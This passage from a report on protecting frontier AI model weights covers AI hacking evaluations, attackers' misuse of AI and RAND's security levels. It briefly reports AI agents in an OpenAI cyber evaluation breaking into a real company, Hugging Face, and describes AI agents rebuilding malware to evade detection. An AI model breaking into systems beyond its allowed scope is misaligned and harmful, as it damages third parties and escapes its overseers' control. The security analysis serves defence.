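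This reasoning holds only if the model is for sale. When a lab checks customers' identities, hides the model's reasoning or keeps its strongest system for selected partners, it blocks distillation, and stealing the weights becomes the main way to get the same abilities. A state would also most want these systems, since labs tend to withhold models that are good at things like finding software flaws. An intelligence service would have another reason to prefer the weights, because it could use the model without showing the owner its questions.

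So the two effects probably apply to different groups. Commercial developers who want a good general model will mostly keep distilling while they can, and tighter controls will slow them down more than push them to steal weights. But tighter access makes a break-in more valuable to intelligence services that want a restricted model. A lab that withdraws a model from sale because it is dangerous should therefore protect its weights better at the same time.

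## How AI systems have changed attack and defence since 2024

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that contractors at one of its suppliers later used without permission. The company says the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers. It therefore offered the model to selected defenders first, so they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduces this programme. About 50 organisations took part at the start, and Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

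AI models' hacking abilities improved quickly. In spring 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking exercises, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested these abilities since 2023.

### Simulated attacks

The simplest of AISI's tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into one prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. A real intrusion combines dozens of such tasks across many machines, so AISI also builds ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish.

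The range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment, because it got stuck among the office computers.

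AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better a few weeks later. The December results in the table come from a third range, "Zero Energy", which has much stronger defences.

| Published | Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
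| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Failed every time |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved in every completed run; median 42.6 hours and $429 |
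| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved in every completed run; median 15.4 hours and $168 |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the later version of Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Some observers had thought that Anthropic was exaggerating, because the two models scored about the same. Epoch AI found that these sceptics were partly right about the earlier version, but that many of the tests first used for the comparison were too easy to show the difference. AISI's figures fit this explanation. With ten attempts each, the gap between three successes and six could be chance, but only the newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower.

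AISI also measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. The tasks can now measure little further progress, because only six take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

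### What the test ranges leave out

The Last Ones range has no defenders. In a monitored company, an alarm may lead staff to shut the intruder out, which can undo days of the intruder's work. On the range, a model can keep making conspicuous attempts, and a failed one wastes only tokens. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

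AISI built Zero Energy to narrow this gap, with help from the security company SpecterOps and advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate domains for office, management and research systems, a dedicated machine for administrators, protected internal traffic and endpoint protection. The designers did not deliberately include an attack path. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models received one objective, administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain, and worked out for themselves how to achieve it. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

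The result has important limits. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was watching the alarms, and the machines lacked the latest patches. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it did not work well on the simulated machines. A configuration mistake in the range's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so the test measured their ability to get through separate layers less well than AISI intended. "Every completed run" also excludes any run that did not finish.

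Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees.

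The absence of defenders matters more when attacks are fast. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs took less than 15.4 hours, whereas intruders in Mandiant's cases for 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days. An intruder as fast as the model would finish long before the typical victim noticed. The State Department's team, which investigated its alerts within a day, might have had time to interfere.

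Zero Energy resembles a frontier lab more closely than The Last Ones does, because a lab also has a research network that it wants to keep separate from its office computers. But the test ended at administrative control and did not require the models to move terabytes of data out.

### How attackers use AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, including reconnaissance, testing for flaws, collecting credentials and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in and deciding what to take. The model sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented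 public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

Some security researchers doubted the account because Anthropic had not named the victims or published technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other companies could use to check the story or search their own networks. Critics added that a company selling AI has an interest in making its models look powerful. The percentage is also hard to interpret, since automated scanners did much of the repetitive work of hacking long before language models. It would be more useful to know how much skill the AI replaced, which the percentage does not measure.

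Anthropic's next major account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It gives readers more to check than the previous account did, including technical traces for several cases. The table summarises five of the cases.

| Attacker | Reach | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking operators whose activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Ran much of the phishing, organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and rebuilt malware when security products detected it |
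| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searched network equipment for unknown flaws and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for extortion | Several companies and, through them, thousands of customer organisations | Searched for credentials and copied data; one break-in went from a single stolen token to full control of a cloud environment in about three hours |
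| One French-speaking political activist | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Helped develop a new exploit and build a search engine for stolen personal data |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Repeated one successful attack with small changes for each company |

The last case bears most directly on frontier labs. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed. But he obtained working keys to commercial AI services from a company that evaluates or builds on such models, and then ran further attacks at that company's expense. Several other attackers also used stolen keys, which save them money and make their activity appear under the rightful owner's name.

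Attackers still made their most important decisions themselves: they selected targets, reviewed what the AI had found and decided how to profit from it. In several of the worst cases, a person directed every step. Attackers mostly used familiar methods, such as phishing, using stolen credentials and exploiting unpatched edge devices. Anthropic argues that what has changed is the cost of labour, because one operator can now run campaigns that used to need a team.

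The cases all come from Anthropic, which chose the most notable ones and can see only what happens on its own service. Some outside evidence supports them. Microsoft described the Russian-speaking operators' hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July, two months before Anthropic published its account. Anthropic found no use of Mythos-class models in these hacking operations. This suggests that restricting those models helped, but an attacker with access to one might also have been better at avoiding detection.

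In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and the research organisation METR reported the breach the following month. It is stronger evidence that such systems can break into a real company than any test on a simulated network.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to search their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, or more than 200 a day over about six weeks. Worldwide reports of flaws in the most severe class had previously averaged about eight a day. The two figures are based on different definitions of severity, so the true increase is smaller than their ratio, but still large.

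Finding these flaws protects nobody until someone fixes them. Anthropic writes that progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws and now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them. A maintainer must first confirm that a reported flaw is real and work out what it allows, then fix it without breaking other functions. AI can help with both steps, but users still have to install the fix. Lasse Collin already could not keep up with ordinary contributions to XZ, so a hundred flaw reports would have been of little use to him.

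Attackers can find a flaw by studying the patch that fixes it. Criminals already use AI to try to exploit these flaws before companies install the patches, and the NCSC now advises companies to patch within hours instead of days. Owners should take equipment off the internet if nobody can scan, patch or monitor it, and until then they should assume it may already be compromised.

In June, Anthropic expanded the programme to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it replaced the closed programme with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. Wider access lets more defenders search their systems, but it also means more people could misuse an account or lose control of it.

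AI models can find configuration mistakes as well as flaws in code. AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to search a test copy of its own research platform for such mistakes. It found and fixed several, including one in its cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI's own experts on hacking by AI had missed it. The excessive permissions on Microsoft's test application were a similar mistake, and a search like this might have found them before Midnight Blizzard did.

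### Who gains the advantage

The argument that AI favours attackers is that it reduces the work of replacing detected malware. Security companies write rules that recognise known malicious programs, and an attacker whose program was recognised used to need time and skilled staff to build another. The Russian-speaking operators had AI agents that monitored security products and altered the malware until it passed. Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", though it says that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". The argument is strong for defences that look for known programs but weaker for those that look for unusual behaviour, such as the State Department's mailbox rule, which Storm-0558 could not have evaded by rebuilding a program.

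In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC describe three uses of AI for defenders: hardening systems, detecting and investigating attacks, and automating the response. They think organisations that prepare now can keep an advantage over attackers as models improve. Defenders have some lasting strengths. They can read their own source code, test it before release and change their networks whenever they like, and repairing a flaw closes it to every attacker at once. Companies such as Anthropic can also give them the best models first. But these strengths help only organisations that act on what they find, and the telephone companies that left default passwords on their routers already had the means to discover them.

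A different argument is that the advantage will go to whoever spends more on computing. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept getting further as its token budget rose to 100 million, and expects it would have got further with more. If this continues, a side that can pay for ten times as much searching should usually find more, which would favour states and large companies over small organisations.

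At these prices, a large budget seems less decisive, at least for now. A successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, so nearly any attacker could afford several attempts if the model were available without safeguards. A defender has to spend more because it must search all its systems and repeat the search whenever they change, while an attacker can stop after finding one way in. Large budgets matter more once the easy flaws are gone and each remaining one takes a long search to find.

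The balance therefore probably differs from one organisation to another. Attackers have gained most against organisations with old equipment and few security staff. A frontier lab is better placed than almost anyone to defend itself, since it has ample computing power and can use its newest model to search its own network for flaws months before outsiders have access to that model. It will lose this advantage if it doesn't fix the flaws before the model's release. AI-assisted searches also don't stop an engineer like Ding from copying documents he is allowed to open.

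### The warning on encryption

AI systems' improving mathematical ability may also weaken encryption. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in some current cryptographic systems. The agency called this, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

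On the same day, the agency and two other government bodies issued a calmer joint statement, which said that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam said in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the two statements address different issues. The joint statement is about breaking well-made encryption today, while the warning is also about adversaries who store encrypted data now, hoping to read it later.

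Outsiders cannot judge how serious the discovery is because the officials did not identify the companies or the weakness. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, reports that the discovery is separate from a highly theoretical result Anthropic published earlier that week. Anthropic's result concerned the newer, post-quantum methods, so it does not explain the urgency about older ones.

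Attackers who store encrypted data to decrypt later are less of a threat to model weights than to most secrets, because a ten-year-old model will be worth little. A weakness in digital signatures would be more dangerous to a lab, because an attacker who could forge signatures might immediately create valid logins or fake software updates, much as Storm-0558 created tokens with a stolen key. Nobody has said publicly that the new discoveries allow this. Any unpublished method of breaking encryption would be worth stealing, which gives intelligence services another reason to break into the labs.

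### What this does to the attacker scale

RAND's OC scale, which ranks attackers from amateurs to the top operations of leading states, measures an operation by its people, time and money. AI weakens the link between these resources and what an attacker can do. The activist who reached 14 organisations worked alone. An OC1 operation's budget of $1,000 would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and an OC2 budget of $10,000 would pay for 59. In 2024 an attacker would have needed experienced professionals to get through a network like Zero Energy. A defence that RAND's experts would have rated as adequate against criminals in 2024 therefore protects less now.

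Criminals do not yet have such models without safeguards. They would get them once open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, become as capable. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on the ranges. That is a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

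Adding these lags to the closed models' release dates gives a rough forecast.

| Ability | First closed model and date | Open-weight equivalent, lag of 4 to 7 months | Open-weight equivalent, lag of 6 to 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing an attack on an undefended network | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | August to November 2026 | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| Completing an attack on a hardened network without human defenders | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | January to April 2027 | March to July 2027 |

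The later dates in each date range are more plausible for complete intrusions, because GLM-5.2 was further behind on cyber ranges than on short tasks. However, AISI tested few cyber ranges and cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will match jumps as large as Mythos Preview's. Haigh, of the NCSC, assumes a lag of four to six months and reaches a similar date, and he expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. He advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

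Price is unlikely to delay criminals much. AISI estimates that a full attempt on a cyber range costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6. Criminals who steal keys to commercial models don't have to wait for open ones, but they have to get past the safeguards and may lose access at any time.

AI brings criminal groups closer to states in software attacks, which is how attackers got into MITRE and probably into many of the telephone companies. It does not make these groups equal to intelligence services, because states keep advantages that a better model does not supply, such as legal cover and the means to recruit insiders. States can also use AI, and may have models or knowledge of undisclosed software flaws that criminals lack.

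AI has had the least effect on defences that work regardless of the attacker's skill. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows an expert AI as much as an amateur, provided that neither can change its settings, and a program running elsewhere can't reach weights on a machine with no network connection. Patching, alarms and login checks still help, but a lab that relies on them has to keep testing them against the newest models.

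## RAND's five security levels and what each requires

A lab choosing among dozens of possible defences needs to know which attackers each would stop. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues tried to work this out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the RAND study that introduced the five security levels. By then, several AI companies had promised to match their security to the danger of each model but had not yet made concrete plans to do so.

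### Interviews, attack vectors and scores

The team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security posts, and another four had previously worked at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

The team compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, from the interviews and published sources, and grouped them into nine categories. Some involve software, such as running unauthorised code or misusing stolen credentials. Others involve breaking into a building, tampering with a supplier's products or bribing an employee. The team normally listed a vector only if there was evidence that it had succeeded in a real attack. It made exceptions for vectors that several experts knew had succeeded in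 attacks that never became public, and for some new kinds of attack on AI systems that most of the experts who commented thought likely.

The experts then judged how likely an attacker at each of the five levels of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent. The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with only the most widely available security, roughly SL1. If a vector was designed to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the company had that defence.

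An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if more steps remain, so a score of 5 for bribery does not mean that a leading state has an 80 per cent chance of stealing a model by bribing someone. The scores also account for whether the attacker would be willing to try, given the cost and risk. The team asked the experts to correct its first estimates, then held workshops where the experts could argue with one another.

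### From scores to levels

Defences against an attack vector generally start at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector.

For example, RAND's full table gives scores of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5 for attackers' chances of exploiting flaws in the machine-learning software that runs a model. An amateur scores 1, so SL1 needs no special measures. A lone professional scores 2, a chance of 20 to 40 per cent, so defences start at SL2, where the company updates its software frequently, follows a standard for secure programming and pays outsiders who report flaws. Criminal groups and insiders score 4, so at SL3 the company cuts down the outside code in any program that handles the weights, which leaves fewer places to find a flaw.

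The table shows this and seven other vectors.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Level at which defences should start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw that already has a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding an extra, less secure copy of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL2 |
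| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Side-channel attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

A side-channel attack extracts secrets from physical traces of a computer's activity, such as the electromagnetic signals it gives off. SL4 includes protection against the simplest of these attacks.

The last column applies the rule mechanically, but the team did not always follow it. Under the rule, extra copies of sensitive data should concern even an SL1 company, since an amateur scores 2, yet SL1 requires little more than keeping such data inside the company. The requirement to control how many copies of the weights exist and where they are kept starts at SL2. The scores were only one input to the levels. Nevo and colleagues explain that they also considered how the measures work together and revised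 the levels repeatedly with the experts.

Nine of the 38 vectors score 1 for every attacker below OC4, though the number given is eight in the study's text and about a dozen in its summary. The nine include side-channel attacks, armed break-ins and planted employees. A company that plans only for criminals can reasonably ignore them, so a good corporate security programme may have no defence against some attacks a state can carry out.

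### What changes from SL1 to SL5

RAND describes a benchmark for each level, a list of measures that together should roughly achieve that level. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it. The benchmarks cover five settings: training, research on large models, use inside the company, the service offered to the public, and copies that run on another organisation's machines.

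| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Inside the company, with encryption where possible | Only on servers, never on laptops | On dedicated devices under central control | In isolation, with a hardware limit on output |
| Staff | Basic training for new employees | Regular compulsory training | Insider threat programme | Advanced programme, occasional integrity tests |
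| Testing | Internal reviews | Outside reviews, rewards for reported flaws | An elite outside team with access to designs and code | Repeated attempts to steal the weights |
| Independent layers of security | No set number | No set number | Two | Four |

A company can get most of the way to SL1 by using a modern cloud provider and standard security products. RAND advises companies at this level against building their own, because they would probably introduce more flaws than they fixed.

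SL2 consists mostly of good security practice, but the company has to apply it everywhere. The old test account through which Midnight Blizzard broke into Microsoft is the kind of oversight RAND has in mind. SL2 also requires the company to track every copy of the weights on its network, because it can't protect copies it doesn't know about.

At SL3 the company has to assume that some attackers will have access or abilities it did not expect. They may be employees, have a zero-day, or have studied a system for longer than the people who built it. The company can no longer hope to find every flaw, so it reduces the number of places where a flaw would matter. Authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. The company regularly compares its machines with a known good configuration, which should reveal changes like the altered startup script in MITRE's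 network. It also monitors its whole supply chain, which in RAND's list includes air conditioners.

SL3 is also the first level to require defence in depth, which means several independent layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not expose the weights. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer, two layers reduce the chance of getting through to 25 per cent and four reduce it to about 6 per cent. This holds only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account controls all four, an attacker who takes over that account can get past them all.

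SL4 is meant to withstand ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies, which may have many zero-days. RAND therefore no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most important points. The company has to build its critical protections into specialised hardware, which may mean changing how it sets up its data centres, and use confidential computing to protect the weights while a model is running. It also has to make any software that remains exposed small enough to check by hand. These measures sacrifice considerably more speed and convenience than those at lower levels. RAND wants the security team to have the authority to refuse compromises that other departments ask for.

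The hardware limit on output illustrates both the appeal and the difficulty of SL4. Suppose, with invented figures, that a server produces 10,000 tokens of text a second at about four bytes each, so it needs to send only 40 kilobytes a second. If its hardware allowed no more than that, a thief would need about 19 months to send out two terabytes of weights. But a thief who controlled a hundred such servers could do it in less than six days, though customers would receive no answers meanwhile. The experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would severely disrupt legitimate use and still not stop a theft.

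RAND (2024) judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the level meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. It estimated that developing and installing the critical measures might take around five years, so it suggested starting early on the slowest ones. Otherwise, it advised companies to get one level working properly before investing in the next.

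### Controls on insiders

The experts rated bribery and extortion at 4 for OC3, the same score as for a standard operation by an intelligence agency. To bribe an engineer, a criminal needs money and a plausible approach, but no technical skill. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk and that companies should put considerable effort into reducing it.

At SL3 the company allows fewer people access to the weights and requires more than one person to approve sensitive operations. Employees know that the company monitors their use of the weights, and they have a way to report security risks. The outside testers also test what a disloyal employee could do. These controls help against hackers too, because an intruder on an employee's laptop has much the same access as the employee. Requiring several approvals protects less if the intruder can take over several accounts, as happened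 in the second of the two attacks on LiteLLM.

SL4 adds measures against planted employees. RAND's experts thought criminals could not plant employees, and the North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's cases fit this judgement because a state backed them. At SL4 the company occasionally tests its employees' integrity. It also vets investors and others in positions of influence, since a state may find it easier to put pressure on the company than on an engineer.

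The experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. RAND suggests letting researchers run experiments through an interface that does not let them copy the weights, so that the company can keep more of them working on a model without trusting each of them with the file. This seems a better use of effort than arguing over an exact number, but it makes security depend more on whoever writes and maintains the interface.

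### Seven measures for immediate use

RAND picked out seven measures that it wanted frontier labs to put first:

- keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems with controlled access;
- reduce the number of people with access;
- make the interfaces to the model resistant to copying;
- run insider threat programmes;
- build defence in depth;
- hire outside teams that realistically imitate the relevant attackers;
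- use confidential computing to protect the weights while the model is running.

The study's own list puts one more measure before these seven, a security plan that covers every way of stealing the weights. The press release calls all seven feasible within a year, but Nevo and colleagues claimed this only for most of them and singled out confidential computing as harder. Confidential computing was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024, though many experts independently named it as the best next step.

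Most of the list comes from the SL3 benchmark. A lab that adopted all seven measures would be well on the way to stopping criminals and insiders, but would still lack much of what it needs against intelligence agencies. None of the seven was in wide use at the time, according to RAND, even though some, such as limiting who has access, require no new technology.

### How much weight the levels can bear

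The study's findings are least certain for the attackers who matter most. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and at SL3 they argued mainly over details, but above that they disagreed about fundamentals. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If either group is right, a company that spends heavily on SL4 could be wasting its money.

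The experts also differed on which measures contribute most to security, even where they agreed on what to include, so it is hard to say how much protection a company loses by leaving one out. RAND reports these disagreements and says it looked for reasonable compromises where advice conflicted. A compromise between incompatible views may not be the best estimate of what is needed, but a company still has to decide what to build, and the benchmark at least gives it specific recommendations that it can dispute.

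The scores look more precise than they are. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers. The team describes each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average, and it overruled experts whose estimates contradicted known cases. A score of 1 covers attacks ranging from practically impossible to nearly a one in five chance of success, so the rule can leave a level without a defence against an attack that succeeds one time in six.

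The scores measure how attackers would do against a weakly defended company, not how much the defences at SL3 or SL4 would reduce their chances. Experts judged separately that each benchmark stops the attacker category with the same number, but no trial has confirmed this.

Public evidence can't settle the matter because most well-resourced state operations stay secret. RAND therefore accepted the testimony of several experts as grounds for including an attack vector, and warned that its estimates may be too low. It cites states that used new kinds of attack years or even decades before anyone else discovered them. Relying on testimony is sensible when records are missing, but outsiders can't check what the experts said. The study also assumes that a foreign state is trying to copy the weights in secret. A company would have a much harder task if its own government might use force or legal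 power against it.

Some of the scores are probably out of date. RAND marked social engineering, password cracking and the five attacks specific to AI as vectors that could change very rapidly. It did not mark the search for individual zero-days, for which it gave amateurs a score of 1. Two years later, a group that included two undergraduates used AI to find more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. If the amateur score rises to 2, defences against zero-days belong in SL1 under RAND's rule. RAND had said that the scores described the situation at the time and that the benchmarks would need correcting.

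A company can also meet a benchmark on paper without being secure. One SL3 measure limits how many requests a customer can make with the same credentials, partly to hinder distillation, or copying a model through its answers. Anthropic accused Chinese developers of distillation, allegedly using about 24,000 accounts, and a limit on each account would have done little to stop them. RAND gives the example of a company with otherwise thorough security that has left a less guarded copy of the weights somewhere on its network.

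RAND answers that security teams should adapt its benchmarks, which are neither a complete standard nor compliance rules. It chose specific measures because looser frameworks let each company decide what counts as secure, and companies can reach very different answers. That is acceptable when a company risks only its own money, but less so when a theft would harm other people. This is a good argument for having benchmarks, but it doesn't solve the problem of checking that a measure works. The attempts to steal the weights at SL4 are more useful for that than any list. RAND has since examined how compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors get organisations to adopt security standards.

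### The SL3 framework of August 2026

RAND has moved closer to writing a standard itself with *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which turns the third level into 262 controls. The researchers adapted these from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The framework addresses organised cybercrime and insiders, and RAND designed it so that a company could introduce the controls step by step within six to twelve months.

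The catalogue already contained much of what the 2024 study recommended for SL3, including controls for insider threat programmes, staff screening, detecting unauthorised changes to software, and dual authorisation, under which two people must approve a sensitive action. Many security teams and auditors also know the catalogue and can tell whether a company has implemented a given control. The 2024 benchmark for SL3 fits on a page or two and leaves much more to interpretation.

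A company that started from nothing would have to introduce five controls a week to finish in a year. Experts told RAND in 2024 that many organisations already had much of SL1 and SL2 in place, so frontier labs would have fewer controls to add. The schedule is therefore plausible for a company that prioritises the work, but controls introduced quickly may not work well. A longer and more detailed list also increases the risk that a company will concentrate on completing it instead of looking for weaknesses that are not on it.

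The controls cover 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. By the 2024 scores, 29 of the 38 vectors were feasible for criminals or insiders, so the number has hardly changed. AI has since brought criminal groups closer to states in their ability to carry out software attacks. Most of these attacks were already within criminals' reach in 2024, so the change may affect how strong the controls have to be more than the number of vectors.

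### Extending the scale to algorithmic insights

Controls on model weights would have done little to stop Linwei Ding, because he copied documents. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights. They identified 44 attack vectors and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker.

Such insights are very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years old needs about eight times as much computing as one with the latest methods. The developer could remove that disadvantage by stealing the latest methods, without getting any more chips.

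An insight is harder to contain than weights because it is smaller and exists in many places at once, from developers' machines to the memories of everyone who worked on it. All of these places need protection, but technical controls can't cover some of them. An employee may reveal a method in a conference talk or casual conversation without meaning harm, or someone may read it off a screen. An egress limit wouldn't detect the loss, and the company may never learn of it.

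In the 2024 study, experts rated bribery as out of reach for the two weakest classes of attacker. In the study of insights, participants rated human intelligence and similar non-technical threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to leading states. An amateur who cannot bribe anyone may still overhear a conversation, for example. Participants were especially concerned about weaknesses on the defender's side, such as careless staff and poor procedures.

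Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation the main principle, dividing information so that each person and system holds only part of it. The first two levels are largely ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, separate networks, and controls on insiders and suppliers. Compartmentalisation would close or divide forums like the OpenAI one that a hacker read in 2023, but it would also stop some researchers from finding ideas that would improve their own work.

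At ISL4 and ISL5 these burdens become severe. Companies may need isolated buildings with shielding against electromagnetic leaks, staff vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Some of this may be impossible without government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more here than for weights, because a company can secure a file without changing how most of its staff work.

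They do not recommend a particular level. A company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. But it cannot treat the two as separate problems, because whoever gets the weights can learn some of the methods from them. Each insight level therefore assumes adequate protection for the underlying model. At the lower insight level, a state with enough computing power can also steal the company's methods and train a comparable model itself, so strong protection of the weights alone may only delay it.

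## How well the leading AI companies protect their weights now

Anthropic has published more about the security of its weights than its competitors have. It names the attackers it tries to stop, lists ten controls, and admits that it cannot yet stop the most capable attackers.

### The attackers that ASL-3 covers

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, bases a model's protection on the harm it could do. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards are for models that could, for example, give real help to someone trying to make biological weapons. ASL-3 is a separate standard from RAND's SL3. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the first models released with ASL-3 safeguards to May 2025.

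Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February describes two aims for ASL-3. The safeguards should withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model, and they should protect the weights well against most attackers. The second aim covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It excludes:

- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through new combinations of exploits or a compromised employee;
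- about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days;
- sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic's policy used to include its own employees among the attackers it had to stop. About a week before putting ASL-3 into force in May 2025, the company revised the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change as a quiet weakening of the standard.

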